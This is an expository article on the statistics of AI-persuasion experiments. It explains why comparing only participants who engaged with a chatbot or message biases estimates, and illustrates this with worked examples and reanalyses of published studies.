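# Estimating how much AI-written messages persuade the people who engage with them

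## The question, the designs and the terms

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much AI-written text changes what people believe, prefer or do. A researcher randomly assigns some participants to receive a persuasive message or talk with a chatbot (a program that answers in ordinary language), and the rest to receive something else. The researcher then compares the two groups' opinions or actions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because, on average, the groups differ only in what the researcher sent them. But some participants delete the message or leave the chat after one line, so researchers often report a second estimate for the people who engaged. That estimate can be misleading, depending on how they obtained it.

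Suppose a campaign sends an AI-written message to 1,000 voters picked at random from a list of 2,000, and sends nothing to the rest. Three hundred people read the message. A week later the campaign asks all 2,000 how warmly they feel towards the candidate, from 0 to 100, and finds that the average is 1.5 points higher in the group that was sent the message. That 1.5 is the *effect of assignment* (also called the intent-to-treat effect), the difference in average outcome between everyone assigned to each condition, whether or not they read the message. The campaign's analyst wants to know the effect on the 300 who read it. If the message did nothing to the other 700, an average shift of 5 points among readers raises the average across all 1,000 by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points.

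Real campaigns face much heavier dilution. Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that AI platforms now text in the voice of a candidate and hold conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. One such service, Convos, messaged more than 1 million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race and got more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026). That is roughly one conversation per hundred voters. At that rate, a 5-point shift among the people who talked would move the average of everybody texted by 0.05 points. If answers on the scale have a standard deviation of 25, an experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift that small. Analysts would understandably rather look at the people who replied.

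### Why anyone wants the number for readers

The effect of assignment depends on both how many people engage with the message and how much it moves them. If 1,000 people are assigned a message, the effect is 1.5 points whether 300 read it and move by 5 points each or 150 read it and move by 10. A campaign would want to know which it has, because it needs a better subject line if too few people read the message and a better argument if the message moves its readers too little.

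People who assess the risks of AI may also want to measure how persuasive a message is separately from engagement rates, which depend on advertising, habit and novelty and could change quickly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that persuasive conversations with AI increased signing of a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but cautions that such engagement may be difficult to scale outside a paid survey. The separation also matters when comparing persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Readers want that result to reflect what the AI wrote rather than a difference in who stayed to listen.

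Researchers distinguished engaging with a message from being persuaded by it long before chatbots existed. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1968 that persuasion involves reception (attention and comprehension) and then yielding to the message, as Chaiken (1980) summarizes it. The political scientist John Zaller built this idea into the Receive-Accept-Sample model of public opinion in a 1992 book, and Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, lists McGuire among the sources of the book's ideas. In this model, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at rejecting those that clash with their values.

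The evidence supports the first half of that claim better than the second. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over free trade with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65 per cent knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 per cent of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware held opinions no more closely tied to their prior values. Dobrzynska and Blais concede that this is only one election, but point to similar findings by another researcher across thirteen cases. For experiments on AI messages, the first half matters most: people who take in a political message differ from people who don't, even before anyone has tried to persuade them.

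Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied the two steps to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They argue that nearly all earlier work on the political persuasiveness of language models (the systems behind chatbots) measured only acceptance, under *forced exposure*, in which researchers paid or required participants to read the message or hold the conversation. Effects measured this way may not carry over to people who are free to ignore the chatbot.

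### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define "the effect on readers" using potential outcomes. Each voter has two possible answers to the campaign's survey: the one she would give if the campaign sent her the message, and the one she would give if it didn't. The effect on her is the difference between them. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that nobody can observe both answers for the same person, so researchers try to estimate average effects.

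In symbols, Z is *assignment*, the condition chance gives a person: 1 for the persuasive message, 0 for the control. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have under Z = 1, and Y(0) the outcome under Z = 0. The effect of assignment is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over everyone in the experiment. Because chance alone decided who went where, subtracting the average of one arm (one of the groups) from that of the other gives an unbiased estimate of it.

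*Engagement*, written D, is a recorded act of taking in the message, such as opening it or sending a minimum number of replies. D equals 1 for people who engaged and 0 for the rest. It is a *post-treatment variable* because the researcher measures it after assignment, and assignment could have affected it. So it too has two potential values. D(1) is whether a person would engage if sent the persuasive message, and D(0) is whether the same person would engage if sent the control. The data contain only D(1) for people in the persuasive arm and only D(0) for people in the control arm.

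This notation assumes a single version of each treatment and no interference between participants, as *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) sets out. AI makes both assumptions slightly harder to meet. A chatbot writes different text for every user, so the version has to be defined as the system and its instructions, regardless of the text it produces. A participant who forwards a striking message to a friend in the control arm interferes with the friend's outcome.

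### Engagement types and the two target groups

A person's *engagement type* is the pair D(1), D(0). Each can take two values, so there are four types. The table gives an invented headcount and an invented average effect for each type, in a version of the campaign's experiment where the control arm gets a message about recycling instead of nothing.

| Engagement type | D(1) | D(0) | Usual name in studies of noncompliance | People per 1,000 | Average effect of assignment, in points |
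|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engages with either message | 1 | 1 | always-taker | 200 | 4 |
| Engages only with the persuasive message | 1 | 0 | complier | 100 | 7 |
| Engages only with the control message | 0 | 1 | defier | 50 | 0 |
| Engages with neither | 0 | 0 | never-taker | 650 | 0 |

Weighting each effect by its share of people gives back the effect of assignment: 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.5 points.

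The usual names, such as "always-taker", come from trials in which some patients don't take the drug they were assigned, and are misleading here. In such a trial, an always-taker gets the same drug in both arms, so assignment makes no difference to that patient. For this reason, *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) sets the effect for always-takers at zero. But a voter who reads whatever the campaign sends gets a political appeal in one arm and a note about recycling in the other, so assignment can have a large effect on that voter.

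"The effect on people who engage" can now mean two things. The *would-engage group* is everyone who would engage if sent the persuasive message, whichever message they in fact got. In the table that is the first two rows, 300 people per thousand, and the average effect for them is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = 1] = (200 × 4 + 100 × 7) / 300 = 5 points.

The *always-engaged group* is everyone who would engage with either message, the 200 people in the first row, and their effect is

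E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = 1, D(0) = 1] = 4 points.

Both numbers are correct. A campaign about to send the same message to a similar list would want the 5, since it describes the people who will read it. A researcher comparing the content of two messages would find the 4 more useful, because those 200 people would read both. Researchers on internet-based therapy face the same choice. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* distinguishes people who would complete both treatments under comparison from people who would complete the internet treatment if assigned to it. In one health-care trial mentioned in *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects* (2024), analysts in effect study the would-engage group, because they define engagement by events in the treatment group alone and average over whatever those patients would have done in the control group.

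Researchers can identify the would-engage group in the persuasive arm, where it is the people who engaged, but not in the control arm. They can't identify the always-engaged group in either arm, because someone who read the AI message might not have read the note about recycling had they been sent that instead, and vice versa.

Many studies instead report the *engaged-only comparison*, which is the difference in average outcome between the people the researcher saw engage in each arm. In the example, it compares 300 readers of the appeal with 250 readers of the recycling note. The bias comes from the two groups having different members.

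The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named the general framework principal stratification in 2002; a "principal stratum" is what the table calls an engagement type. The course slides *Principal Stratification* credit James Robins with first mentioning the idea in 1986, and Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin with developing it for noncompliance in 1996. Frangakis and Rubin extended it to any post-treatment variable, including survival, as *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes. For example, a researcher might ask how a treatment affects quality of life among patients who would live whether or not they received it. Assignment can change whether a person engages but not the pair of answers that makes up the person's type, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the pair as if it were a characteristic fixed before the experiment, like age. A comparison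 within one type is a causal effect because it compares the same people under two conditions. However, researchers cannot look up a person's type as they can an age.

### Three designs

How much of this matters depends on what the control arm gets.

When a trial compares a message with no message, nobody in the control arm can engage, so D(0) = 0 for everyone. The always-engaged group is therefore empty, leaving only people who would read the message if sent it and people who wouldn't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a large field experiment of this kind. For some recent preprints (papers posted before journal review), the researchers emailed the authors a private link to AI-generated feedback on their manuscript. They sent the control group no such email. Authors revised 4.4 per cent of the manuscripts in the feedback group and 3.9 per cent in the control group.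 Some authors surely never opened the link, so the effect on those who did could be a good deal larger than half a percentage point, but the control group contains no openers to compare them with.

In a message-against-placebo design, the control arm receives a *placebo message*, a message or conversation on an unrelated subject that is meant to leave the outcome unchanged. All four types can now exist, and how many people fall into the two mixed rows of the table depends on how closely the placebo resembles the persuasive message. Chen and colleagues showed their placebo group a video on another topic while the AI groups held a typed conversation, and a person may well sit through a video but abandon a chat. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) used the same format for both groups. Its chatbot either rebutted election rumours before participants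 met them (prebunking) or talked about neutral matters such as voting plans. Matching the format should put fewer people in the mixed rows, though some can still abandon a conversation on a dull subject when they would have stayed for a livelier one.

The third design compares two persuasive messages, such as an AI's against a human's, a personalised one against a generic one, or one model's against another's. Because both arms try to persuade, the effect for the would-engage group is hard to interpret. Suppose a volunteer writes the control message and it argues for the same candidate. The effect for the would-engage group then averages two different comparisons: the AI's argument against the volunteer's for the 200 voters who would read either message, and the AI's argument against no argument for the 100 who would open only the AI's message. The AI could therefore come out ahead just because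 its subject line drew in people who would not have opened the volunteer's message. The effect in the table's third row can also no longer be assumed to be zero, since those 50 people lose a persuasive message when the campaign assigns them to the AI. Only the always-engaged group gives a comparison of the two texts on the same readers. Hackenburg and colleagues combined designs, comparing AI and human persuaders with each other and with a neutral chat.

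### What counts as engagement

The symbol D looks tidy, but somebody has to decide which act earns a 1, and every available record leaves something out.

Email opens are easy to collect. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes a trial in which the shopping app Mercari emailed lapsed users with either a fixed template title or one written by a language model, and counted opens, clicks and unsubscriptions. People see the title before they open the email, so the assigned title partly determines who opens it. An open also doesn't show that anyone read the message. Some mail programs load images automatically, which records an open even when nobody opened the email, and a person who gets the gist from a preview isn't counted.

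Time on page identifies people who dismiss a message immediately, but few of the others who don't read it. Linegar and colleagues count participants as barely engaged if they spent under five seconds on the pages of their assigned article. Five seconds is enough to read about twenty words, and anyone who leaves the page open without reading it will pass any minimum-time test.

Replies are better evidence of attention in a chat, although they miss people who read everything and type little. The number of people counted as engaged also depends on how many replies are required. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a conversation with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 made at least one statement to the chatbot and 73 made at least two. Raising the threshold from one statement to two therefore excludes more than a quarter of the people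 counted as engaged, which changes who is in the would-engage group.

The message can also change people's self-reports. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group saw a label saying their chatbot was an AI and another saw the label plus a disclosure that it meant to persuade them. People who got the disclosure rated the conversation somewhat less enjoyable and felt they had learned less. Keeping only participants who said they enjoyed the chat would therefore remove more people from the disclosure group than from the other.

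Questions about content test whether people took anything in. In the same experiment, 79.1 per cent of the people who got the disclosure recalled it correctly, and 1.4 per cent of those who got only the label reported a disclosure they had not been shown. Recall therefore misses readers who forgot and includes a few who guessed. The choice of measure also affects the result. Assigning people to get the disclosure cut persuasion by 6.66 points on a 100-point scale, while the estimated reduction was 8.57 points among the people whom the recall question identifies as having taken it in.

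Attention questions are harmless if they are asked before assignment, because the message cannot yet have affected the answers, but if they are asked afterwards they are post-treatment variables like the rest. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that about a quarter dropped participants using criteria that the treatment could have affected.

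Engagement in a conversation is a series of decisions. A voter sees an opening line and decides whether to answer, then decides again after each of the chatbot's replies. Whether she goes on depends partly on how interesting or tiresome she found the earlier replies, so the length of the conversation is partly a result of what the AI said.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, conversations with the AI averaged 6.5 turns (a turn being one message from the participant and one reply), against 4.7 with debaters the researchers had coached. Slow human typing doesn't seem to explain the gap, because conversations with an AI held to human speed and message length still averaged 6.4 turns. A rule that kept only conversations of five turns or more would probably discard many more of the debaters' conversations than of the AI's. To find out whether longer conversations gave the AI its advantage, the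 researchers compared whole arms rather than sorting people by conversation length. Conversations with the slowed AI had about as many turns as those with the full-speed AI, but the slowed AI persuaded people 4.2 points less.

A low threshold for engagement limits the problem. If both arms open with the same words, a participant's first reply cannot depend on anything that differs between them. For chats, Linegar and colleagues use a higher threshold, counting anyone who sent fewer than three messages as barely engaged. The chatbot has normally answered twice before a participant sends a third message, so whether they send it can depend on the arm they are in.

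## Why comparing only engaged users gives a biased answer

A comparison of engaged users is fair only if those in one arm are like those in the other. Often they aren't, because a chat about a candidate puts off different people than a chat about recycling does. The people who finish each chat can then hold different opinions of the candidate, even if the chat about the candidate changed nobody's mind.

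### A formula for the bias

In both the persuasive and placebo arms, the people who engage are the always-engaged group plus anyone who engages only with that arm's message.

Let a be the share of the whole sample who would engage with either message, p the share who would engage only with the persuasive message, and c the share who would engage only with the control. Let A₁ be the first group's average outcome if sent the persuasive message, and A₀ its average if sent the control. Let P₁ be the second group's average outcome if sent the persuasive message, and C₀ the third group's average outcome if sent the control.

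Among engaged people in the persuasive arm, the average outcome is

(a·A₁ + p·P₁) / (a + p) = A₁ + [p / (a + p)] × (P₁ − A₁).

Among engaged people in the control arm, it is

(a·A₀ + c·C₀) / (a + c) = A₀ + [c / (a + c)] × (C₀ − A₀).

Subtracting one from the other gives

engaged-only comparison = (A₁ − A₀) + [p / (a + p)] × (P₁ − A₁) − [c / (a + c)] × (C₀ − A₀).

A₁ − A₀ is the effect for the always-engaged group, and the remaining terms are bias. Each bias term is the fraction of an arm's engaged people who would not have engaged in the other arm, multiplied by the difference between their average outcome and that of the always-engaged group.

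Suppose a chatbot promotes a candidate but has no effect on anyone, and the placebo is a chat about recycling. Half the participants would finish whichever conversation they were assigned, and their average support for the candidate is 60 out of 100. Another 20 per cent are opponents, with average support of 40, who would finish the recycling chat but close the one that praises the candidate. The remaining 30 per cent would finish neither. In the persuasive arm, only the first group finishes, so the finishers' average is 60. In the placebo arm, 5/7 of the finishers come from the first group and 2/7 are opponents, so the average is 54.3. Comparing only finishers therefore gives an estimated gain of 5.7 points, although the true effect is zero. In the formula, c / (a + c) is 2/7 and C₀ − A₀ is −20, so subtracting their product also adds 5.7 points.

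A larger experiment would shrink the standard error but not the false effect of 5.7 points. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 25 among finishers, the standard error of this comparison is about 1.5 points, so the false effect is nearly four standard errors from zero. Comparing everyone assigned to each arm, whether or not they finished, would give an estimate of zero on average.

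### Equal engagement rates are no defence

An analyst might have caught that error by noticing that 50 per cent of people finished in one arm and 70 per cent in the other. The people who finish can differ between arms even when the rates match, although researchers often take similar rates as a sign that the comparison is safe.

As in the previous example, half the participants would finish either conversation, their average support is 60, and the chatbot has no effect. But now another 10 per cent are keen supporters, averaging 70, who would finish only the chat about the candidate, and 10 per cent are opponents, averaging 40, who would finish only the chat about recycling. Sixty per cent therefore finish in each arm. The finishers' average is (50 × 60 + 10 × 70) / 60 = 61.7 in the persuasive arm and (50 × 60 + 10 × 40) / 60 = 56.7 in the placebo arm, so the comparison shows a gain of 5 points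 when the true effect is zero.

The difference between the two engagement rates equals p − c, so it shows only the net share of people whose engagement depends on assignment. Such people must exist if the rates differ, but equal rates rule them out only under *monotonicity*, the assumption that any effect of assignment on engagement goes in the same direction for everyone. That assumption is hard to believe when a political message is compared with a neutral one, because the political message will attract some people and repel others.

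The bias is slightly different if the researcher wants the effect for the would-engage group. The formula then becomes

[p / (a + p)] × (P₀ − A₀) − [c / (a + c)] × (C₀ − A₀),

where P₀ is the average outcome under the control for people who engage only with the persuasive message. This version involves only outcomes under the control, so it depends on how the groups would have differed if the campaign had persuaded nobody. In both examples the chatbot has no effect, so the bias is the same for either target.

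### Comparing readers with the whole control arm

When the control arm gets nothing, nobody in it can engage, so an analyst may compare people who read the message with everyone in the control arm. This is a different mistake, because only the readers are a selected group.

Take the campaign that texted 1,000 voters, of whom 300 read the message and moved by 5 points. Suppose that without the message those 300 would have rated the candidate at 62 and the other 700 at 52, because people who already like a candidate are more willing to read about them. The control arm has the same mix, so its average is 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 52 = 55. The readers, after the message, average 67. Subtracting gives 12 points, more than double the true effect on readers. In general, if r is the share who read, the error is

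(1 − r) × (readers' average without the message − non-readers' average without the message),

which here is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

As readership falls, the error approaches the full gap between readers and non-readers. When one voter in a hundred replies to a chatbot, almost everyone in the control arm is someone who would not have replied. Comparing readers with non-readers inside the persuasive arm is even more biased, because it counts the whole 10-point gap as persuasion and gives an apparent effect of 15 points.

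### When the bias vanishes and which way it runs

Comparing only engaged users gives the right answer for the always-engaged group if nobody's engagement depends on which message they were assigned, so that p and c are both zero. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by recording engagement before the two messages diverge, as the next section explains.

Comparing only engaged users also gives the right answer if the people whose engagement depends on assignment have the same average outcomes as the always-engaged group. This would happen if people left for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a ringing doorbell. The two parts of the bias can also cancel out by chance, but researchers could not tell from the data whether this had happened.

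Similar opinions beforehand aren't enough to make the engaged-only comparison right for every group. In the invented headcount from the previous section, the persuasive message moved the always-engaged group by 4 points and the people who engaged only with that message by 7. If every group had started from the same average, the comparison would give 5 points, which is right for the would-engage group but 1 point too high for the always-engaged group.

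The direction of the bias depends on who leaves. If opponents stop reading a message they dislike, the remaining readers are friendlier, and the message looks more persuasive than it was. Opponents who enjoy an argument can bias the estimate the other way. If the 20 per cent in the first example would finish the political chat, because they want to tell the chatbot it is wrong, but abandon the one about recycling, the same arithmetic gives −5.7. The chatbot would then seem to have driven people away from the candidate when it had not.

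The comparison can also be biased when one message is more inviting than another. In Montgomery and colleagues' model, a person engages when the pull of the treatment plus some trait of their own, such as interest in politics, passes a threshold. A more inviting message draws in people with less of that interest, so the engaged people in its arm are less interested on average. If people with more interest also tend to support the candidate more, this lowers the message's apparent effect. In this model, an unmeasured trait that affects both engagement and the outcome is enough to cause the bias, even if neither the treatment nor engagement affects the outcome.

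### Balance checks

A table comparing the ages, education and party loyalties of the engaged people in the two arms can reveal bias if the groups differ. Similarity on these traits doesn't rule out bias, though researchers often present it as reassurance.

A check on a few hundred people often misses differences large enough to matter. Suppose 300 people engage in each arm, and those in the persuasive arm were already 2 points more favourable to the candidate before the experiment began, which is more than the campaign's effect of assignment. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so a conventional significance test would miss the imbalance about five times in six.

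The table also covers only what the researcher measured. Two groups can match on age and party while one contains more people who are curious, lonely or inclined to argue with an AI. A researcher who asked about prior opinions can adjust for them. In persuasion studies this removes much of the risk of bias, because a person's opinion before a message is usually the best predictor of their opinion after it. The gaps in the formula are then between people who started with the same opinion, but they can still differ from zero. If two voters both begin at 40, the one who stays to the end may be more open to changing her mind.

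Some researchers check whether average engagement differs between arms. Montgomery and colleagues give two reasons why this check can't rule out bias. Failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the difference is exactly zero, and an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different individuals. The example with 60 per cent engagement in both arms shows how much bias such opposite effects can cause.

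### How published experiments went wrong

Conditioning on a post-treatment variable means dropping people based on their value of that variable or controlling for it in a statistical model. Montgomery and colleagues found one or both in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed (46.7 per cent). In nine of the 75, the article's own analysis had shown that the treatment affected the variable. The articles are more than a decade old, so the figure may not describe current practice, but they appeared in leading journals, where reviewers might have been expected to object.

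To show how much this can distort results, the three researchers ran an experiment in April 2017. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, then a justice on Colorado's Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The sample leaned Democratic, and the mention of Trump lowered support by 0.21 points.

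The researchers then split the sample by how close each participant felt to Eid politically, using a question about her views that they had asked after the biography. Among people who placed themselves within a point of her on a seven-point scale, the mention of Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26. Among everyone else, it appeared to lower support by 0.46. Both results were highly significant but biased, because reading about Trump had made Eid seem about a point more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. Those who felt close averaged 3.7 on the scale from liberal to conservative in the control arm and 4.6 in the Trump arm, so the apparent rise in support came from comparing moderates with conservatives.

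Participants' ideology was fixed before the experiment and balanced between the arms. Sorting participants by an answer they gave later upset that balance. An analyst who keeps only the participants who felt that a chatbot understood them, or who rated the conversation as worthwhile, is also sorting by a later answer and can unbalance the arms in the same way.

Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which some players contributed to a common pot and another player, the authority, could penalise them. The original study excluded groups in which the authority had targeted someone who did contribute, and it controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds. Showing players less information had no clear effect on how they treated a salaried authority when the reanalysis used all the data without those controls, but the effect became statistically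 significant with the exclusions and controls. The study's most secure result was the effect of paying authorities out of the penalties they collected when players could see everything. That effect shrank by more than a third when the reanalysis applied the exclusions without the controls.

Many researchers consider it good practice to drop people who fail a manipulation check, a question asked after the treatment to test whether participants noticed or understood it. But this can cause the same bias. Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson point out that different kinds of people may fail under different treatments even when the pass rates are equal. Montgomery and colleagues cite a further result from Aronow, Baron and Pinson that, in a general setting, it is often impossible to put any finite limit on the resulting bias. For AI messages, the manipulation check would be a quiz on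 what the chatbot said. A quiz about a dense argument on housing policy may have the same pass rate as one about recycling bins, but different kinds of people would probably pass each.

In some experiments, the outcome doesn't exist for people who don't engage. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, discusses studies that send officials or employers messages from invented people and vary the sender's apparent race or gender. Whether the recipient replies is a sound outcome, but many researchers also compare how friendly the replies are, using only the replies they received. Coppock found that seven of 20 experiments on legislators and nine of 29 on employers conditioned on a response in this way.

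Coppock reanalyses one such experiment, in which White, Nathan and Faller emailed local election officials to ask what the sender needed to do to vote. Officials answered 70.5 per cent of emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8 per cent of those with Latino names. Among the replies, those to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. But that comparison left out the officials who ignored the Latino voters. When Coppock included every official by counting an unanswered email as not friendly, the gap widened to 6.1 points and became statistically significant. This gap measures something different, because it combines not replying with replying coldly, but random assignment justifies the comparison. For officials who would have replied to either name, the data alone can only place the effect of a Latino name on the rate of friendly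 replies between a 66-point decrease and a 65-point increase.

Researchers who study AI persuasion face the same problem when they measure the tone of people's replies to a chatbot, or the size of donations among those who gave. Opinions are easier to handle because people who ignored the message still have them, and researchers can ask what they are.

### A trial in which the chatbot changed who stayed

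The bias arises only if assignment changes engagement, and being assigned a chatbot can raise or lower it. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 Belgian secondary school pupils to learn about income tax with ordinary course materials, a generic chatbot, or a chatbot built around the Flemish curriculum and the Belgian tax code. Compared with ordinary materials, assignment to the tailored chatbot raised the share of pupils who completed the module by 9.7 percentage points, while assignment to the generic one lowered it by 5.0. These pupils were being taught rather than persuaded, but comparing only those who completed the module would create the same problem for an analyst.

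The table shows who finished in each arm and gives two estimates of how much each chatbot added to pupils' test gains compared with ordinary materials. The estimates are in standard deviations.

| Arm | Pupils who finished | Finishers' average score before the module | Estimated effect, finishers only | Estimated effect, all pupils, counting a gain of zero for those who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
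| Generic chatbot | 201 of 870 | 0.385 | 0.063 | −0.002 |
| Ordinary materials | 235 of 799 | 0.371 | – | – |
| Tailored chatbot | 300 of 771 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.036 |

The paper's completion rates for the separate arms are not all consistent. For example, its text gives 19.3 per cent for the arm with ordinary materials, but the counts above imply 29 per cent. The regression estimates and the counts give the same ordering of the arms, which is what matters here.

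In arms where fewer pupils finished, those who did had been stronger at the start, as the threshold model predicts. In the generic arm, finishers had clearly higher earlier scores and more self-confidence than pupils who gave up. In the tailored arm, the gap in scores was smaller and there was no gap in confidence. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte conclude that only the most able and confident pupils persisted with the generic tool.

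A balance check between the two chatbots' finishers would probably have missed this. Their earlier scores differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. That difference is too small to be statistically significant in groups of 201 and 300, but it is larger than any of the effects on test gains in the table.

Among finishers alone, the generic chatbot looks almost five times as good as the tailored one, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and grades. Counting all the pupils reverses the order. But the all-pupil figures are also uncertain, because about three-quarters of the pupils had no final test score and the researchers gave each of them a gain of zero. The tailored arm had fewer of these zeros, so part of its chatbot's measured effect comes from more pupils taking the test. When the researchers instead gave the missing pupils the finishers' median gain, the tailored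 chatbot's effect fell to 0.008 and the generic one's rose to 0.012. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that chatbot design affects who finishes, but much weaker evidence about which chatbot taught more.

Selection was even more severe two months later, when only 141 pupils had follow-up scores. Among them, the tailored chatbot seemed to improve retention by 0.39 standard deviations. Across the full sample, with missing outcomes filled in, the estimate was −0.03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also reports a gain of 0.36 for pupils who finished because of the tailored chatbot. That estimate uses a method meant to correct for selective engagement, but the researchers calculated it from the same 141 pupils, so it cannot correct for which pupils had follow-up scores.

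### Dropout and exclusions in AI persuasion experiments

If a participant gives up on the chatbot but answers the final survey, the researcher can still count her in the arm she was assigned to, and the estimated effect of assignment remains unbiased. If she also quits the survey, her outcome is missing. Any comparison of the remaining participants is then an engaged-only comparison in which "engaged" means "finished the study", and the same formula applies.

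The main experiments handle the first kind of leaving well. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which predates the contest with expert debaters, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid British participants a fixed fee that required only two turns of conversation. Persuasive conversations averaged seven turns. The analysis includes people who gave a final opinion, however long they chatted. Participants had to pass a writing test before they were assigned to an arm, so the test could not unbalance the arms.

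The share of people who left the study varied with what they were given. In one experiment, 3.1 per cent of those assigned to talk with the AI model GPT-4o left before giving a final opinion, as did 3.1 per cent of the control group and 4.3 per cent of those given a 200-word message to read. Among people assigned to the smallest model tested, which was barely persuasive, 10.6 per cent left, evidently because the model was poor at conversation.

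One of the study's main findings is that conversation persuades more than a static message, by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o. The formula shows how much selection would produce this difference if conversation had no real advantage. Selection could bias the comparison most if everyone who left one arm would have finished the other. In that case, people who would finish only the conversation would make up 4.4 per cent of its finishers, and people who would finish only the static message would make up 3.2 per cent of its finishers. Selection is very unlikely to explain the whole 2.9 points, because the average opinions of these two groups would each have to differ from everyone else's by about 38 points, in opposite directions, after adjusting for earlier opinions.

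As a different check, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each missing final opinion with the person's opinion before the conversation. This raised the estimated advantage of conversation slightly, from 2.94 to 3.09 points, and lowered it from 3.60 to 3.44 in a later experiment with another model, GPT-4.5. The check assumes that people who left had not changed their minds. Nobody can verify that, but so few people were missing that the assumption hardly matters.

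*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) tested whether warning people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade makes them harder to persuade. Across two experiments, warnings cut attitude change by about 48 per cent. Dropout leaves more doubt about this result, because participants had to complete at least three exchanges with the chatbot, and warned participants might well have been less willing to do so.

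In the first experiment, 1.2 per cent of the unwarned group and 0.9 per cent of the warned group left after assignment. By the same worst-case calculation, selection could have produced the estimated 1.8-point reduction only if the people who left differed from the rest by about 85 points. In the second experiment, 7.9 per cent of the unwarned group left, compared with 10.3 per cent of those who saw the general warning and 11.6 per cent of those who were also told which way the chatbot would argue. For that last group, a difference of about 16 points could account for the whole 3.5-point reduction.

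For the bias to exaggerate the warning's benefit, the people who left because of the warning would also have to be the ones the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded most. But suspicious people seem more likely to leave when warned, and they are probably harder to persuade. If so, the bias would hide part of the warning's benefit. Orchinik and Rand found no statistically significant difference in dropout between conditions, although the last comparison came close. A test of dropout rates cannot detect a change in who leaves, so the low dropout in the first experiment is better evidence for their conclusion.

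They also excluded 312 of 2,361 recruits in the first experiment and 144 of 1,555 in the second for failing attention and bot checks. They list these people ahead of those who dropped out before randomisation, which suggests that the checks came before randomisation too. If so, the exclusions affect which people the results describe but don't bias the comparison.

More people tend to drop out when researchers follow up weeks later. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, then recontacted them more than a month later. Sixteen per cent did not return. Among those who returned, about 34 per cent of each person's immediate change in candidate preference remained. When the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had reverted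 completely, the figure fell to 25 per cent. Excluding low-quality data was one of their robustness checks, so their main results do not depend on it.

The 34 per cent comes from relating each participant's later change to their immediate change. Lin and colleagues chose this over a plain comparison of the two assigned groups because, they argue, people whom the chatbot didn't move at first can only add noise later. The plain comparison gave an effect of similar relative size, 26 per cent of the original, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their method is more precise because it uses the immediate change, which was measured after assignment, but they acknowledge that it is correlational and open to confounding. For instance, a voter who was already drifting towards Harris would show both an immediate and a lasting change that the chatbot did not cause.

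### The argument from dilution

Analysts who prefer to compare only engaged users usually argue that people who never opened a message cannot have been persuaded by it, so including them pulls the estimate towards zero and makes a persuasive message look weak.

If only one person in a hundred replied in a trial, a near-zero effect of assignment doesn't show that the conversations were unpersuasive.

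Comparing everyone also reduces precision. If 30 per cent of people read a message, an experiment that compares everyone needs more than three times as many participants as one that could somehow compare only the would-be readers in each arm. At 1 per cent readership, it needs a hundred times as many. Needing so many more participants may make the study impossible for a small research team.

Removing non-readers from the persuasive arm is fair only if the researcher can remove the same kind of people from the control arm. But in a placebo trial, an engaged-only comparison keeps the people who engaged with the placebo, and they aren't necessarily the people who would have read the persuasive message. If the control arm gets no message, nobody in it can engage, so the comparison has no control group.

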